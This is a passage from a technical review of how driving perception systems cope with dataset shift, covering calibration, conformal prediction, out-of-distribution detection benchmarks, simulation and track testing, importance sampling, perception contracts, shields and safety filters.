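In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that several more recent photograph classifiers are underconfident on familiar images. One of these, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 9.4%, while an older design was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 3.8%. The newer networks' ECE fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on the second ImageNet test set, which Recht and colleagues built, while the older networks' ECE rose by 2 to 5 points.

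This is better news for safety than the older results, but part of the improvement comes from two errors cancelling. A shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. For example, a network might have 77% confidence and 86% accuracy on clear images, but 73% confidence and 76% accuracy in light fog. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 3 only because the network started out too cautious. If the developer had first recalibrated it to 86% confidence on clear images, it might have had 82% confidence in the fog, 6 points too high. Hekler and colleagues observed this effect in a network called EVA, whose ECE at the two highest levels of distortion was 1.8 and 3.4 points worse with temperature scaling than without it. They also found that results on web photographs did not carry over to medical images, so they may not carry over to driving either.

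### Calibration of driving models

Studies of driving scenes broadly agree with the older results. *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift* (2021) reports that ensembles improved calibration in networks that label every pixel of a street scene, particularly when the networks were trained on simulated images and tested on real ones. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) compared successive generations of such networks and found that newer ones were much more accurate after a shift but still poorly calibrated.

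In the most recent test, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and ran them on a second dataset of fog, rain, snow and night images. The standard detection score fell by as much as 62.9% at night. Confidence matched accuracy best in detectors from the YOLO family. DETR, a detector of another type, kept only 69% of its clear-weather score on average across the four conditions. Because the clear and adverse images come from different datasets, some of these losses may be due to differences in cameras and streets. The night images contain only 22 trucks, too few to support any conclusion about trucks.

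The usual measure of calibration in object detection ignores missed objects. It compares a detector's confidence with its precision, the share of its boxes that contain what the label says, and an object without a box has no confidence score. If a detector draws ten boxes with 90% confidence, nine of them correct, and misses ten other pedestrians, its calibration error is zero. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites an experiment in which shift hurt a driving detector mainly by making it miss objects. In another experiment, on artificially foggy streets, recalibration improved the match between confidence and correctness, but the boxes were still less accurate than in clear air.

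Recalibrating for new conditions normally requires labels from those conditions. According to the survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a detector can also be overconfident about one class or object size and underconfident about another, which a single temperature cannot correct. The survey adds that poor calibration undermines methods that adapt a detector by training it on its own most confident labels, because some of those labels are wrong and the training reinforces the errors.

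In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for new labels by varying the temperature from object to object. They record the detector's internal features for objects it found correctly in training and estimate where those features are dense or sparse. A new object whose features lie in a sparse region gets a different temperature from one in a dense region. On nuScenes, this calibrated both a camera detector and a lidar detector better than standard methods did, on familiar and shifted data. The method works only if the objects that the detector gets wrong also have unusual features.

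Vision-language models can also express confidence in words. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which such models stated nearly 100% confidence in objects that were not in the image. When a driving model produces written reasoning, a confident mention of an object is therefore weak evidence that the object exists.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it from the 1990s onwards. It works with any classifier, including a badly calibrated one. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

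1. Set aside n labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the classifier did badly, such as 1 minus the probability of the correct label.
3. Sort the scores. For a target of 1 − α, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff.
4. For each new input, include every label whose score would be at or below the cutoff.

With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.28. The box with the person and the bicycle had probabilities of 0.45 for pedestrian, 0.30 for bicycle, 0.17 for background and 0.08 for vehicle, so its set is {pedestrian, bicycle}. A rule that required one class to reach 0.50 discarded this box. The conformal set leaves out "background", so the planner can infer that something is probably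 there. For a predicted position, the score can be the distance between the predicted and actual positions, which gives a circle around the prediction.

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes informally as the data being equally likely to appear in any order. If the 99 examples and the new one are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The proof assumes nothing else about the classifier or the data, so the guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, although its prediction sets are larger.

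The method still needs many labelled examples to guarantee that failures are rare. The cutoff is one of the n scores only if n is at least 1/α − 1, so a guarantee of one failure in a million takes 999,999 labelled examples. With fewer, the cutoff is infinite and every prediction set contains every label.

#### Coverage after a shift

Exchangeability fails when the calibration examples were collected by day and the new input at night. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured how such a failure affects conformal prediction intervals, using data from wind-tunnel tests of aircraft wing sections. The intervals were meant to contain the right value 90% of the time. Across 5,000 trials, they did so 90.2% of the time without a shift. When the researchers resampled the test data to create covariate shift, coverage fell to 82.2%, nearly doubling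 the failure rate.

They then gave each calibration score an importance weight. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, if the shift makes difficult inputs more common, the cutoff rises and the sets grow. With the true weights, coverage returned to 90.8% on average, but it varied more from trial to trial. Uneven weights reduce the effective number of examples to roughly

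(w_1 + … + w_n)² / (w_1² + … + w_n²)

Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration encounters are in work zones, and the car moves to a route where half of all encounters are in work zones. Each work-zone example then gets a weight of 50 and each ordinary one about 0.5, so the 1,000 weighted examples provide only about as much information as 40 equally weighted ones. In real driving, developers also have to estimate the weights.

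*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds the loss of coverage without assuming covariate shift. If the examples are independent and each old example's distribution is at total variation distance d from the new example's, coverage falls by at most about 2d. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With a 90% target and a distance of 0.02, coverage would be at least about 86%. Between day and night images the distance is close to 1, so this version of the bound guarantees nothing. A tighter version compares only the distributions of the scores, which may change much less than the images do, but measuring that change requires labels from the new conditions.

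On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch. Giving more weight to recent data kept coverage close to 90%. In electricity forecasting, the correct answer arrives soon after each prediction. The method might also suit forecasting a cyclist's path, because the car can observe within seconds where the cyclist went. It is harder to apply to detection, because nobody on board labels the objects the car has just passed.

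#### Coverage within a slice

Even without a shift, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all inputs, so coverage may fail completely on one type of input. If work zones make up 1% of encounters, a method can reach 90% overall by covering 90.9% of ordinary encounters and none in work zones. When work zones rise to 5%, overall coverage falls to 86%. Coverage can also fail for a whole class. If one box in 100 contains a pedestrian, sets with 99% coverage could leave "pedestrian" out of every one of those boxes.

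A developer can calibrate each slice and class separately, which restores the guarantee within each one if its own data is exchangeable. Each then needs enough labelled examples of its own. For example, a guarantee about pedestrians in work zones at night requires enough labelled pedestrians from work zones at night.

### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work

A detector of out-of-distribution inputs scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes inputs that are unfamiliar to the model from inputs outside the operational design domain. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the domain but unfamiliar to the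 model. A network may also have failed to learn a sign that was in its training data because of how the developer tuned it. A detector that looks for unfamiliar images could easily miss this last kind of failure. Some monitors check the sensor instead of the scene, as Tesla's camera-degradation warnings do.

The cheapest scores use the classifier's existing outputs. One is the maximum softmax probability, with low confidence taken as a sign of unfamiliarity. Its weakness is that the softmax discards the overall size of the raw scores. Subtracting 3 from each of the scores 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and 1.0 leaves all four probabilities unchanged, even though the network now has much less evidence for every class. The energy score keeps this information by using

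−log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

which rises from −2.8 to 0.2 when all the scores drop by 3. Higher energy counts as less familiar.

Feature-distance methods instead measure how far a new object's internal network features lie from those of the training examples, for instance from the average features of the nearest class. A ladder in the road might be confidently labeled "fence" even though its features lie far from those of every fence in the training data. Density methods, like the one Beemelmanns and colleagues use, fit a probability distribution to the training features and flag objects in sparse regions. A good detector does not necessarily give good probabilities. In driving scenes with the sun high or just below the horizon, *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) found that density and related methods were better than softmax scores at picking out wrong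 labels after a severe shift, but their probabilities were less well calibrated.

SafeML, introduced by Aslansefat and colleagues, compares batches of data instead of single inputs. In *Keep your Distance* (2022), the system stores recent inputs in a buffer and compares them with trusted training data. For each feature, it plots a curve for each dataset showing the share of inputs below each value, then measures the distance between the two curves. If 20% of training images but 70% of recent ones fall below a given brightness, the curves are 0.5 apart at that point. The system resamples the data to check whether chance could explain the distance. It accepts the classifier's predictions if the distance is below a threshold. Otherwise, an operator may have to intervene. The classifier's accuracy tended to fall as the distance grew.

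*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists autonomous driving among SafeML's applications and notes that a German standard on uncertainty in machine learning cites the method. *Q-SafeML* (2025) describes choosing the threshold as a remaining difficulty. A batch method like SafeML suits lasting conditions, such as fog or a dirty lens, but a single ladder barely changes the distribution of 1,000 frames. A 1,000-frame buffer also takes 100 seconds to fill at ten frames a second. SafeML has no labels either, so in the earlier example of tall, narrow shapes it would give the same distance whether the error rate was 10% or 26%.

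### Benchmark results

*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most demanding driving benchmark for this task, with recordings from real roads by day and night, and in rain and snow. The networks label each lidar point as one of 19 known classes, but the test scenes also contain objects that were absent from training, such as ladders, shopping carts and fallen signs. The main measure is the share of ordinary points that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unusual ones.

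The best system, LIDO, which uses feature-based scores, wrongly flagged 32.7%. Several combinations of network and score flagged nearly everything. With one network, the maximum softmax probability did worse than chance. Given a random unusual point and a random ordinary one, it rated the unusual point as more unfamiliar only 26% of the time. The network was usually more confident about the ladder than about the road. A different score raised this figure to 90% for the same network but gave only 45% with another, so a developer has to test a score on the specific network before choosing it.

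Adding cameras did not reliably help. In one network, cameras raised the standard score for recognising known classes from 35 to 48 on familiar scenes, but lowered it from 31 to 28 on the test scenes and made every measure of unfamiliarity worse at ranking points. Yan and colleagues also set each detector's threshold using separate validation scenes, as a developer would have to. Of all the test points that were unusual, flagged by LIDO, or both, only about 1% were both.

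Ensembles do not solve this problem. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 37.3% for an ensemble at the same 95% detection rate on another lidar benchmark, where the unfamiliar objects include buckets, chairs and surfboards. Averaging several networks evidently improves probabilities more than it improves the detection of unfamiliar objects.

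Results with cameras are much better and have improved quickly. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark of unusual objects in road scenes, a leading method from 2022 wrongly flagged 40.8% of ordinary pixels, and one from 2024 flagged 2.0%. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, report these results along with those of their own system:

| Ordinary pixels wrongly flagged at 95% detection | SegmentMeIfYouCan, unusual objects | SegmentMeIfYouCan, small obstacles | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
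|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA (2023) | 11.6% | 0.5% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| UNO (2024) | 2.0% | 0.2% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| PixOOD (2026) | 54.3% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| LARAD (2026) | 2.5% | 0.07% | 4.0% | 11.6% |

No method is best on every benchmark. PixOOD has the lowest false-alarm rate on Lost & Found but by far the highest on SegmentMeIfYouCan's unusual objects, while LARAD's results are nearly the reverse. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weak result on Lost & Found to the dataset's tiny, isolated obstacles, since LARAD relies on the layout around an object. Differences in training partly explain the gap between camera and lidar results. LARAD was trained on images with artificial anomalies, whereas the DriveOSS detectors were not trained on any unusual objects. Good results on one benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will handle objects of another size or in other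 weather.

### What ordinary data can teach a detector

A developer can't collect examples of every unusual object, so a detector has to draw the line between ordinary and unusual with data mostly from one side. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), the journal version of a 2022 paper by Zhen Fang and colleagues, proves limits on when this is possible. Detection is learnable, in its sense, if an algorithm that trains only on ordinary data gets ever closer to the best achievable error as the data grows, whatever the unusual inputs turn out to be. Let π be the share of unusual inputs. A necessary condition is

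lowest total error = (1 − π) × lowest error on ordinary inputs + π × lowest error on unusual inputs

The condition requires a single rule to do as well as possible on both kinds of input at once, which is impossible when the two overlap. Suppose a low, dark shape on the road is sometimes a shadow, which is ordinary, and sometimes a strip of tyre of a kind absent from training. A rule does best on ordinary inputs by never flagging the shape and best on unusual inputs by always flagging it, so no rule can do both. The right compromise depends on how common tyre strips are, which cannot be learned from ordinary images, however many are collected. The paper also identifies a setting without overlap in which detection is learnable only if the model can represent practically every possible rule.

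These results rule out a universal guarantee, but detectors can still work on the inputs that cars meet. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, object that the theory is far more pessimistic than experience. The earlier definition of learnability requires one amount of data to be enough for every possible distribution. If the amount may depend on the distribution, detection becomes learnable in several cases where it was impossible under the earlier definition. This is a fair theoretical reply, but it gives developers little practical assurance, because the amount of data they need depends on the distribution of future unfamiliar inputs, which they don't know.

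### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unusual frames, wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, and meets one unusual frame in 10,000. A million frames contain 100 unusual ones, of which it catches 95. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995. The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.2%

At ten frames a second, the car would get a false alarm every two seconds. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%, or one ordinary frame in 10,500. The camera benchmarks do not show that this is achievable, because they measure false alarms per pixel rather than per frame. Even a per-pixel rate of 0.07% would flag about 700 pixels in a one-million-pixel frame.

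If an alarm is right 0.2% of the time, the probability of a collision is lower still, because most unusual frames would not lead to a crash. If one in 20 would, the probability after an alarm is about 0.01%. That is too low to justify braking, which requires a probability above about 0.1% if a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop. It is also below the 0.02% threshold for easing off in the earlier example. A car that slowed every two seconds would also create risks that the harm of a single needless stop doesn't include.

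Combining frames can reduce the false alarms. Suppose the car reacts only when three frames in a row are flagged, and an unusual object stays in view for all three. If the errors are independent, the detector flags all three frames of an unusual object 86% of the time and three ordinary frames 0.0125% of the time. About 41% of alarms would then be right. Correlated errors remove much of this gain, as they do with missed pedestrians. If 1% of ordinary stretches contain something that triggers the detector in every frame, such as a reflection in a puddle, only about 0.8% of alarms would be right. Yan and colleagues tested only single frames and left the use of earlier frames to future work, so DriveOSS gives no evidence about how correlated real false alarms are.

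A detector can also flag only inputs that matter to the driving task. In DriveOSS, an unknown object counts as unusual only if it is on or right beside the surface where cars drive, so a bench far from the road does not count. Mu and colleagues point out that a traffic cone is harmless at the roadside but dangerous in the lane. They trained LARAD on more than 6,000 images in which they had moved ordinary background objects onto the road. If all correct alarms but only 2% of false alarms concern something in the car's path, ignoring everything outside that path raises the share of correct alarms from 0.2% to about 9%. The share rises to about 30% with the three-frame rule and the puddles as well.

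That warning would be useful, but it depends on the car correctly identifying its own path. Snow that hides an obstacle may also hide the edge of the road, so the filter can fail along with the detector. On DriveOSS, LIDO's score for recognising known classes fell from 58 on familiar scenes to 41 on the test scenes.

Lasting conditions such as fog take up more of a car's driving time than single strange objects do, so a larger share of alarms about them are correct. If 5% of a car's minutes are in fog, and a detector catches 95% of foggy minutes and wrongly flags 5% of clear ones, half of its alarms are correct. This makes it much easier to detect that weather has taken the car outside its operational design domain than to detect a single strange object.

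The alarms are most clearly useful for collecting data, because a false alarm then takes up only some storage and a few seconds of a reviewer's time. In the example, the 50,090 flagged frames contain 95 of the 100 unusual ones, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain about five, so reviewers who label flagged frames find unusual cases 19 times as fast. Developers can then add those cases to the training data. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers decide before deployment how to respond to each kind of alert, immediately and when they later correct the system. The main weakness of this approach is that it misses failures in which the detector scored the object as ordinary and the classifier was wrong with high confidence. To find those, developers also have to label a random sample of the unflagged frames.

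## Simulation and track tests of the whole vehicle

Whether a detector's mistake hurts anyone depends on what the car does next. At 40 miles per hour, a car needs about 23 metres for a hard stop. Suppose its detector misses a pedestrian for one second, and the car travels 18 metres in that time. If the pedestrian was 60 metres ahead when that second began, the car still has 42 metres and stops easily. If the pedestrian was 30 metres ahead, the car has only 12 metres and hits them at about 28 miles per hour. Both cases count as ten missed frames in an accuracy score.

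An engineer can instead weight each mistake by how far it changes the planned path. The planner runs twice on the same scene, once with the detector's output and once with the correct labels. If the planner gives each possible path a probability, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between the two plans:

KL = sum over paths of p_correct × ln(p_correct / p_detected)

The divergence is zero when the plans agree. Suppose that with correct labels the planner gives braking a probability of 0.9 and carrying on 0.1. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the lane and these probabilities swap, the divergence is 1.76. If it misses a parked car behind a barrier, the probability of braking might fall from 0.12 to 0.10, a divergence of 0.002. The detector misses one object in each case, but the divergence is more than 800 times larger for the pedestrian.

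The measure depends on the planner. If the planner would not have braked even with correct labels, missing the pedestrian appears harmless. The comparison also covers only a single moment. Testing what happens after the car acts on its mistake requires a closed-loop test.

### Offline scores and closed-loop failures

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) compares offline and closed-loop tests of three networks that learned to steer from recorded human driving. A simulator generated 90 scenarios that together covered every pair of values of 32 settings, such as weather and road shape. A network passed the offline test if its average steering error was less than 2.5°. It passed the closed-loop test if the car it steered stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The thresholds roughly correspond, since a car travelling at 19 miles per hour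 drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds if its direction is off by 2.5°.

| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed closed-loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The offline and closed-loop tests disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of scenarios for the three networks. Of the 224 closed-loop runs that failed, 150 had passed the offline test. In the only two disagreements of the opposite kind, the network failed offline but passed in closed loop because the road was too short for the car to drift far.

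Small errors had accumulated. In one scenario the steering error stayed below 1°, yet the car ended more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. The average size of the errors does not measure this drift because it ignores their direction. A constant 1° error in heading moves the car sideways by about 15 centimetres a second, while errors that alternate between 1° left and 1° right largely cancel, even though their average size is the same.

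These networks failed 83% of their closed-loop runs, so they were far worse than anything a company would put on the road, and the share of failures that offline testing misses could be different for a good system. That share also depends on the thresholds used to define failure, though many disagreements between the two tests remained when the offline limit was halved. But errors accumulate in any car that steers by its own camera. The study also looked for conditions in which offline testing would be enough, but its best rule for predicting when the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time.

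### From the simulator to a physical track

Most closed-loop tests run in simulation, so it matters whether simulated failures predict physical ones. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares a 1:16-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track with a simulated copy of the car, track and room. Three network designs drove 50 laps in each environment without a failure. The researchers then distorted the camera images during driving with 19 types of corruption at five severities. They scored each lap from 0 for a clean run to 15 for leaving the track permanently in the first sector.

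Of the 285 combinations of network, corruption and severity, 58% had the same score in both environments, 27% scored worse on the physical car and 15% scored worse in simulation. Agreement was easy where the corruption was overwhelming, as with artificial weather, where about five runs in six left the track and did not return in each environment. The environments differed much more under changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, with 18 clean laps out of 45 in simulation and 7 on the real track.

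Of 86 simulated runs without a failure, 25 failed when repeated on the physical car. Repeating only the half in which the network's uncertainty was higher in simulation would have caught 21 of those 25 failures. This uncertainty is a sensible guide to what to test first, but missing four failures in 25 is too many to support a claim that failures are rare.

The networks' outputs did not obviously explain the gap. In normal conditions, the steering angles in simulation and on the physical car were statistically indistinguishable, but the physical car followed a more jagged path. The paper suggests noisier images and the delay between a steering command and the wheels' response as causes. Simulation was sometimes the harder test. Of 36 deliberate attacks on the images, 16 did more harm in simulation than on the physical car, and none did less.

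Each environment had its own networks, trained on its own images, whereas a developer would normally run the same network in both. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from training rather than the simulator.

### The same output for a different reason

A simulated test and a real one can also give the same result for different reasons. A network might steer correctly on a real street by following the lane markings, and on the simulated street by following an artefact in the sky. Fog that hides the markings would then affect the real car but not the simulated one.

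Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They paired 96 real street images with synthetic versions of the same scenes made by ten image generators. They ran both versions through three fixed networks, one that predicts a steering angle, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks lane lines. For each image, an algorithm searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the network's output by a set amount. The locations of the changed pixels show which parts of the image the output depends on. The researchers then compared the map of these locations for each real image with the maps for its synthetic versions.

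Agreement between outputs correlated only weakly with the distance between the maps, at +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. On two further scenes, all three correlations were close to zero. If matching outputs implied matching evidence, the correlations would be strongly negative, because the distance between the maps would shrink as agreement improved. In the synthetic images, the networks tended to rely less on poles, traffic lights and vegetation.

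Of the 2,880 combinations of scene, generator and network, 426 (14.8%) ranked high for both apparent fidelity and mismatched evidence, hardly more than the 13.5% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. A high rank is only relative to the other combinations, and agreement between lane-line outputs averaged just 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An example that the paper presents as close agreement scored 0.20. Many of the lane-line cases therefore match poorly in output as well as in evidence.

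To check that their method detects a real difference, Safaei and colleagues retrained two copies of the steering network. One learned to read the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image, and the other learned to ignore the patch and use the road. Both copies matched the original network's outputs equally well. The first copy's evidence map was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the chance level, and it was 2.1 times as far from the original network's map as the second copy's map was.

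This is good evidence that the method can catch a steering network that gives the right output for the wrong reason. A similar control did not work for the other two networks. A second way of computing the maps agreed well with the first for drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but not for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11), so the map for any single image is not very reliable. Safaei and colleagues recommend using the method to flag doubtful simulations and do not treat a good score as evidence of safety.

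### Scenario tests and reconstructed crashes

Developers usually build libraries of difficult scenarios rather than simulate ordinary traffic and wait for something to go wrong. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo draws virtual scenarios from its public-road recordings and closed-course tests, and creates others from scratch. Thousands of them require immediate braking or steering to avoid a collision. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the car is the responder in these scenarios, meaning it has to react to another road user's surprising action. Waymo used them in deciding whether to start driverless service in San Francisco and Phoenix.

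Scenarios also come from moments when a human test driver takes over. Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) includes every real contact and every contact predicted this way over more than 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area. The predicted contacts capture near-misses that a crash count would leave out. But they depend on how the simulation moves other road users after the takeover, since nobody observed what those road users would have done without it.

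Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of real crashes. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) used the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. When the simulated Waymo car replaced the vehicle that started the crash, it avoided every crash without an urgent manoeuvre. When it replaced the other vehicle, it prevented an estimated 82% of the crashes. Waymo's own account, *replaying real life* (2021), covers 72 crashes and reports that the car avoided or mitigated all of them except those in which another vehicle struck it from behind. The crashes it avoided or mitigated include all 20 simulations with a pedestrian or cyclist.

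These results are encouraging about the crashes that people cause. They are less informative about a car's own weaknesses, because every case in the set is one that human drivers failed to handle. The set would not include a situation that people handle easily but a neural network does not, such as an odd arrangement of cones. Waymo's sensors also did not record the crashes, so any test of perception in them depends on synthetic sensor data. Even if the cases were a random sample, 20 successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 14%, by the zero-failure bound.

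### Oversampling dangerous traffic

A library of hard scenarios does not give a crash rate, because it does not record how often each scenario occurs. Importance sampling can supply the missing step. The tester makes dangerous events more common than they are on the road, then corrects the result with importance weights:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over crashes of P(x) / q(x)

Here n is the number of tests, P(x) is the probability that the traffic in test x occurs on real roads, and q(x) is the probability that it occurs in testing.

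Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and the tester simulates this on one trip in ten. Each trip with a cut-in then has a weight of 1/10,000. If 1,000 simulated trips produce 20 crashes, all after cut-ins, the raw crash rate is 2% and the weighted rate is two in a million. Ordinary simulation would take about 500,000 trips to produce one crash.

Real traffic is harder to exaggerate well, because many vehicles each make a decision ten times a second. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the exaggeration. The surrounding vehicles normally behave as they do in large datasets of human driving. At critical moments, the network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes an aggressive move. The weight of a test is the product of P/q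 over all its steps.

Training such a network is difficult because almost none of the data contains a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded the time steps in which the other vehicles' actions could barely affect the risk, which were more than 99% of the total. They also found that a network trained only on traffic it had generated underestimated the crash rate, because it could learn to avoid producing crashes that were hard to evaluate. They therefore collected the training data under a fixed policy.

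In a simulation of 400 metres of two-lane highway, the test car crashed 1.58 times per ten million runs with natural traffic and 3.2 times per thousand runs with the trained traffic. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed within the precision of the test. Measuring the overall rate to within 30% took 190 million runs with natural traffic and 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The trained traffic would need nearly 300 crashes for this, compared with about 30 for natural traffic, because its crashes have unequal weights and each provides less information.

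Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln, running the open-source driving software Autoware, among virtual vehicles on two empty test tracks in Michigan. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other to reach a precision that would take an estimated 25 million and 21 million runs in ordinary traffic. They had simplified the traffic model for these experiments, so the results show how fast the method is but do not estimate how often the car would crash on a public highway.

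The method can help with some kinds of shift. If cut-ins are twice as common in a new city, for example, a developer can recompute the weights without repeating the tests. As with any importance weighting, the test traffic must include every event that could cause a crash, and P must be accurate.

The experiment did not test perception, however, because the Lincoln received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio and did not have to detect them with a camera or lidar. To include perception, a tester would have to make missed detections more common and then weight them by how often the detector actually misses an object in that situation. Dataset shift changes that rate, and developers usually do not know it for new conditions.

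### Perception contracts

Engineers can also add software that keeps the car safe despite some perception error. One approach starts with a perception contract, a statement of how wrong the perception system may be in each situation. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give two conditions that a contract must satisfy:

1. Conformance: in every safe state and every environment covered by the contract, the perception system's output lies within the stated range.
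2. Correctness: if the controller acts on any output within that range, the car remains in a safe state.

For example, a contract might specify that the estimated distance to a stationary vehicle is within 10% of the true distance. Suppose the car travels at 40 miles per hour and brakes hard when the estimate falls to 33 metres. The true distance is then at least 30 metres, and the car needs 23 metres to stop. If fog makes the estimate 50% too high, the car starts to brake at 22 metres and hits the vehicle. The proof of correctness is still valid, but it assumes a contract that the detector no longer meets.

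On the road, the car knows only its estimate of the distance, so Miao and colleagues use data to learn which true distances could have produced each estimate. An estimate of 36 metres could come from any true distance between about 33 and 40 metres, and their correction makes the controller act on the riskiest value, 33 metres. In simulated cruise control on various roads and in various weather, they found 45 scenarios in which the original system became unsafe, and the correction kept 33 of them safe. They attribute the other 12 to failures of conformance. The corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average.

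A contract therefore holds under dataset shift only in the environments it was built for, and only if the detector conforms to it there. Miao and colleagues checked conformance on data but did not prove it. If engineers run this check in a simulator whose fog affects the network differently from real fog, the result may not hold on the road.

### Shields for uncertain perception

A shield examines each action that the driving software proposes and blocks those that could lead to danger. An ordinary shield needs to know the true situation. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) built a shield that uses only the perception system's labels and an estimate of how often each label is wrong.

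Suppose a detector labelled the road "clear" in 2 of 100 test images that contained a pedestrian. The true miss rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. Suppose also that the detector labels 95% of clear roads "clear" and a pedestrian is present 1% of the time. After the label "clear", the probability of a pedestrian is 0.02% if the miss rate is 2%, and 0.07% if it is 7%. A shield that lets the car continue only when this probability is below 0.05% would allow it to continue at the 2% miss rate but not at 7%. Scarbro and Mangal's method uses the highest plausible miss rate, so it blocks the action. It also tracks the whole range of beliefs about the situation as new labels arrive.

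Every permitted action is guaranteed to meet a stated level of safety over a limited number of steps, provided that the true error rates lie within the intervals and the model of how the vehicle moves is exact. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of shift. In the first, which resembles label shift, a new driving policy takes the car into some situations more often, but the error rate within each situation stays the same, so the guarantee holds. In the second, the error rates themselves change, and the guarantee holds only while they stay inside the intervals. A snowstorm that raised the miss rate from 2% to 30% would put it far outside its interval.

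A further weakness for driving is that the model assumes the detector's errors are independent given the true situation. Even with a miss rate of 7%, three "clear" labels in a row would reduce the odds of a pedestrian about 2,500-fold, which is far too much if the detector keeps missing the same person. The experiments covered small problems, such as keeping a taxiing aircraft on a runway's centre line. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest of these problems, and a faster version based on sampling lacks the guarantee.

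### Safety filters with wider margins

A safety filter changes the planned action as little as it can while keeping the car away from danger. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

so the car must approach the boundary more slowly as it gets closer. If h is the distance to an obstacle minus a 5-metre gap, and k is 0.5 per second, the car may approach at up to 10 metres per second from 25 metres away and at 2 metres per second from 9 metres away.

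The rule fails if the distance is wrong. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) adds an error margin that grows when the input looks unfamiliar. Yun and Azizan use familiar data to find the largest ratio of the network's actual error to its uncertainty score. On the road, the system multiplies each new uncertainty score by that ratio to get the margin. If the margin grows to 4 metres in the example, the permitted speed at 25 metres falls from 10 to 8 metres per second.

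Researchers trained a network to locate small round obstacles from lidar scans. They then had a simulated one-tenth-scale car drive around large squares, triangles and stars, with 1,000 runs per filter.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from a single network's uncertainty | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin from disagreement within an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

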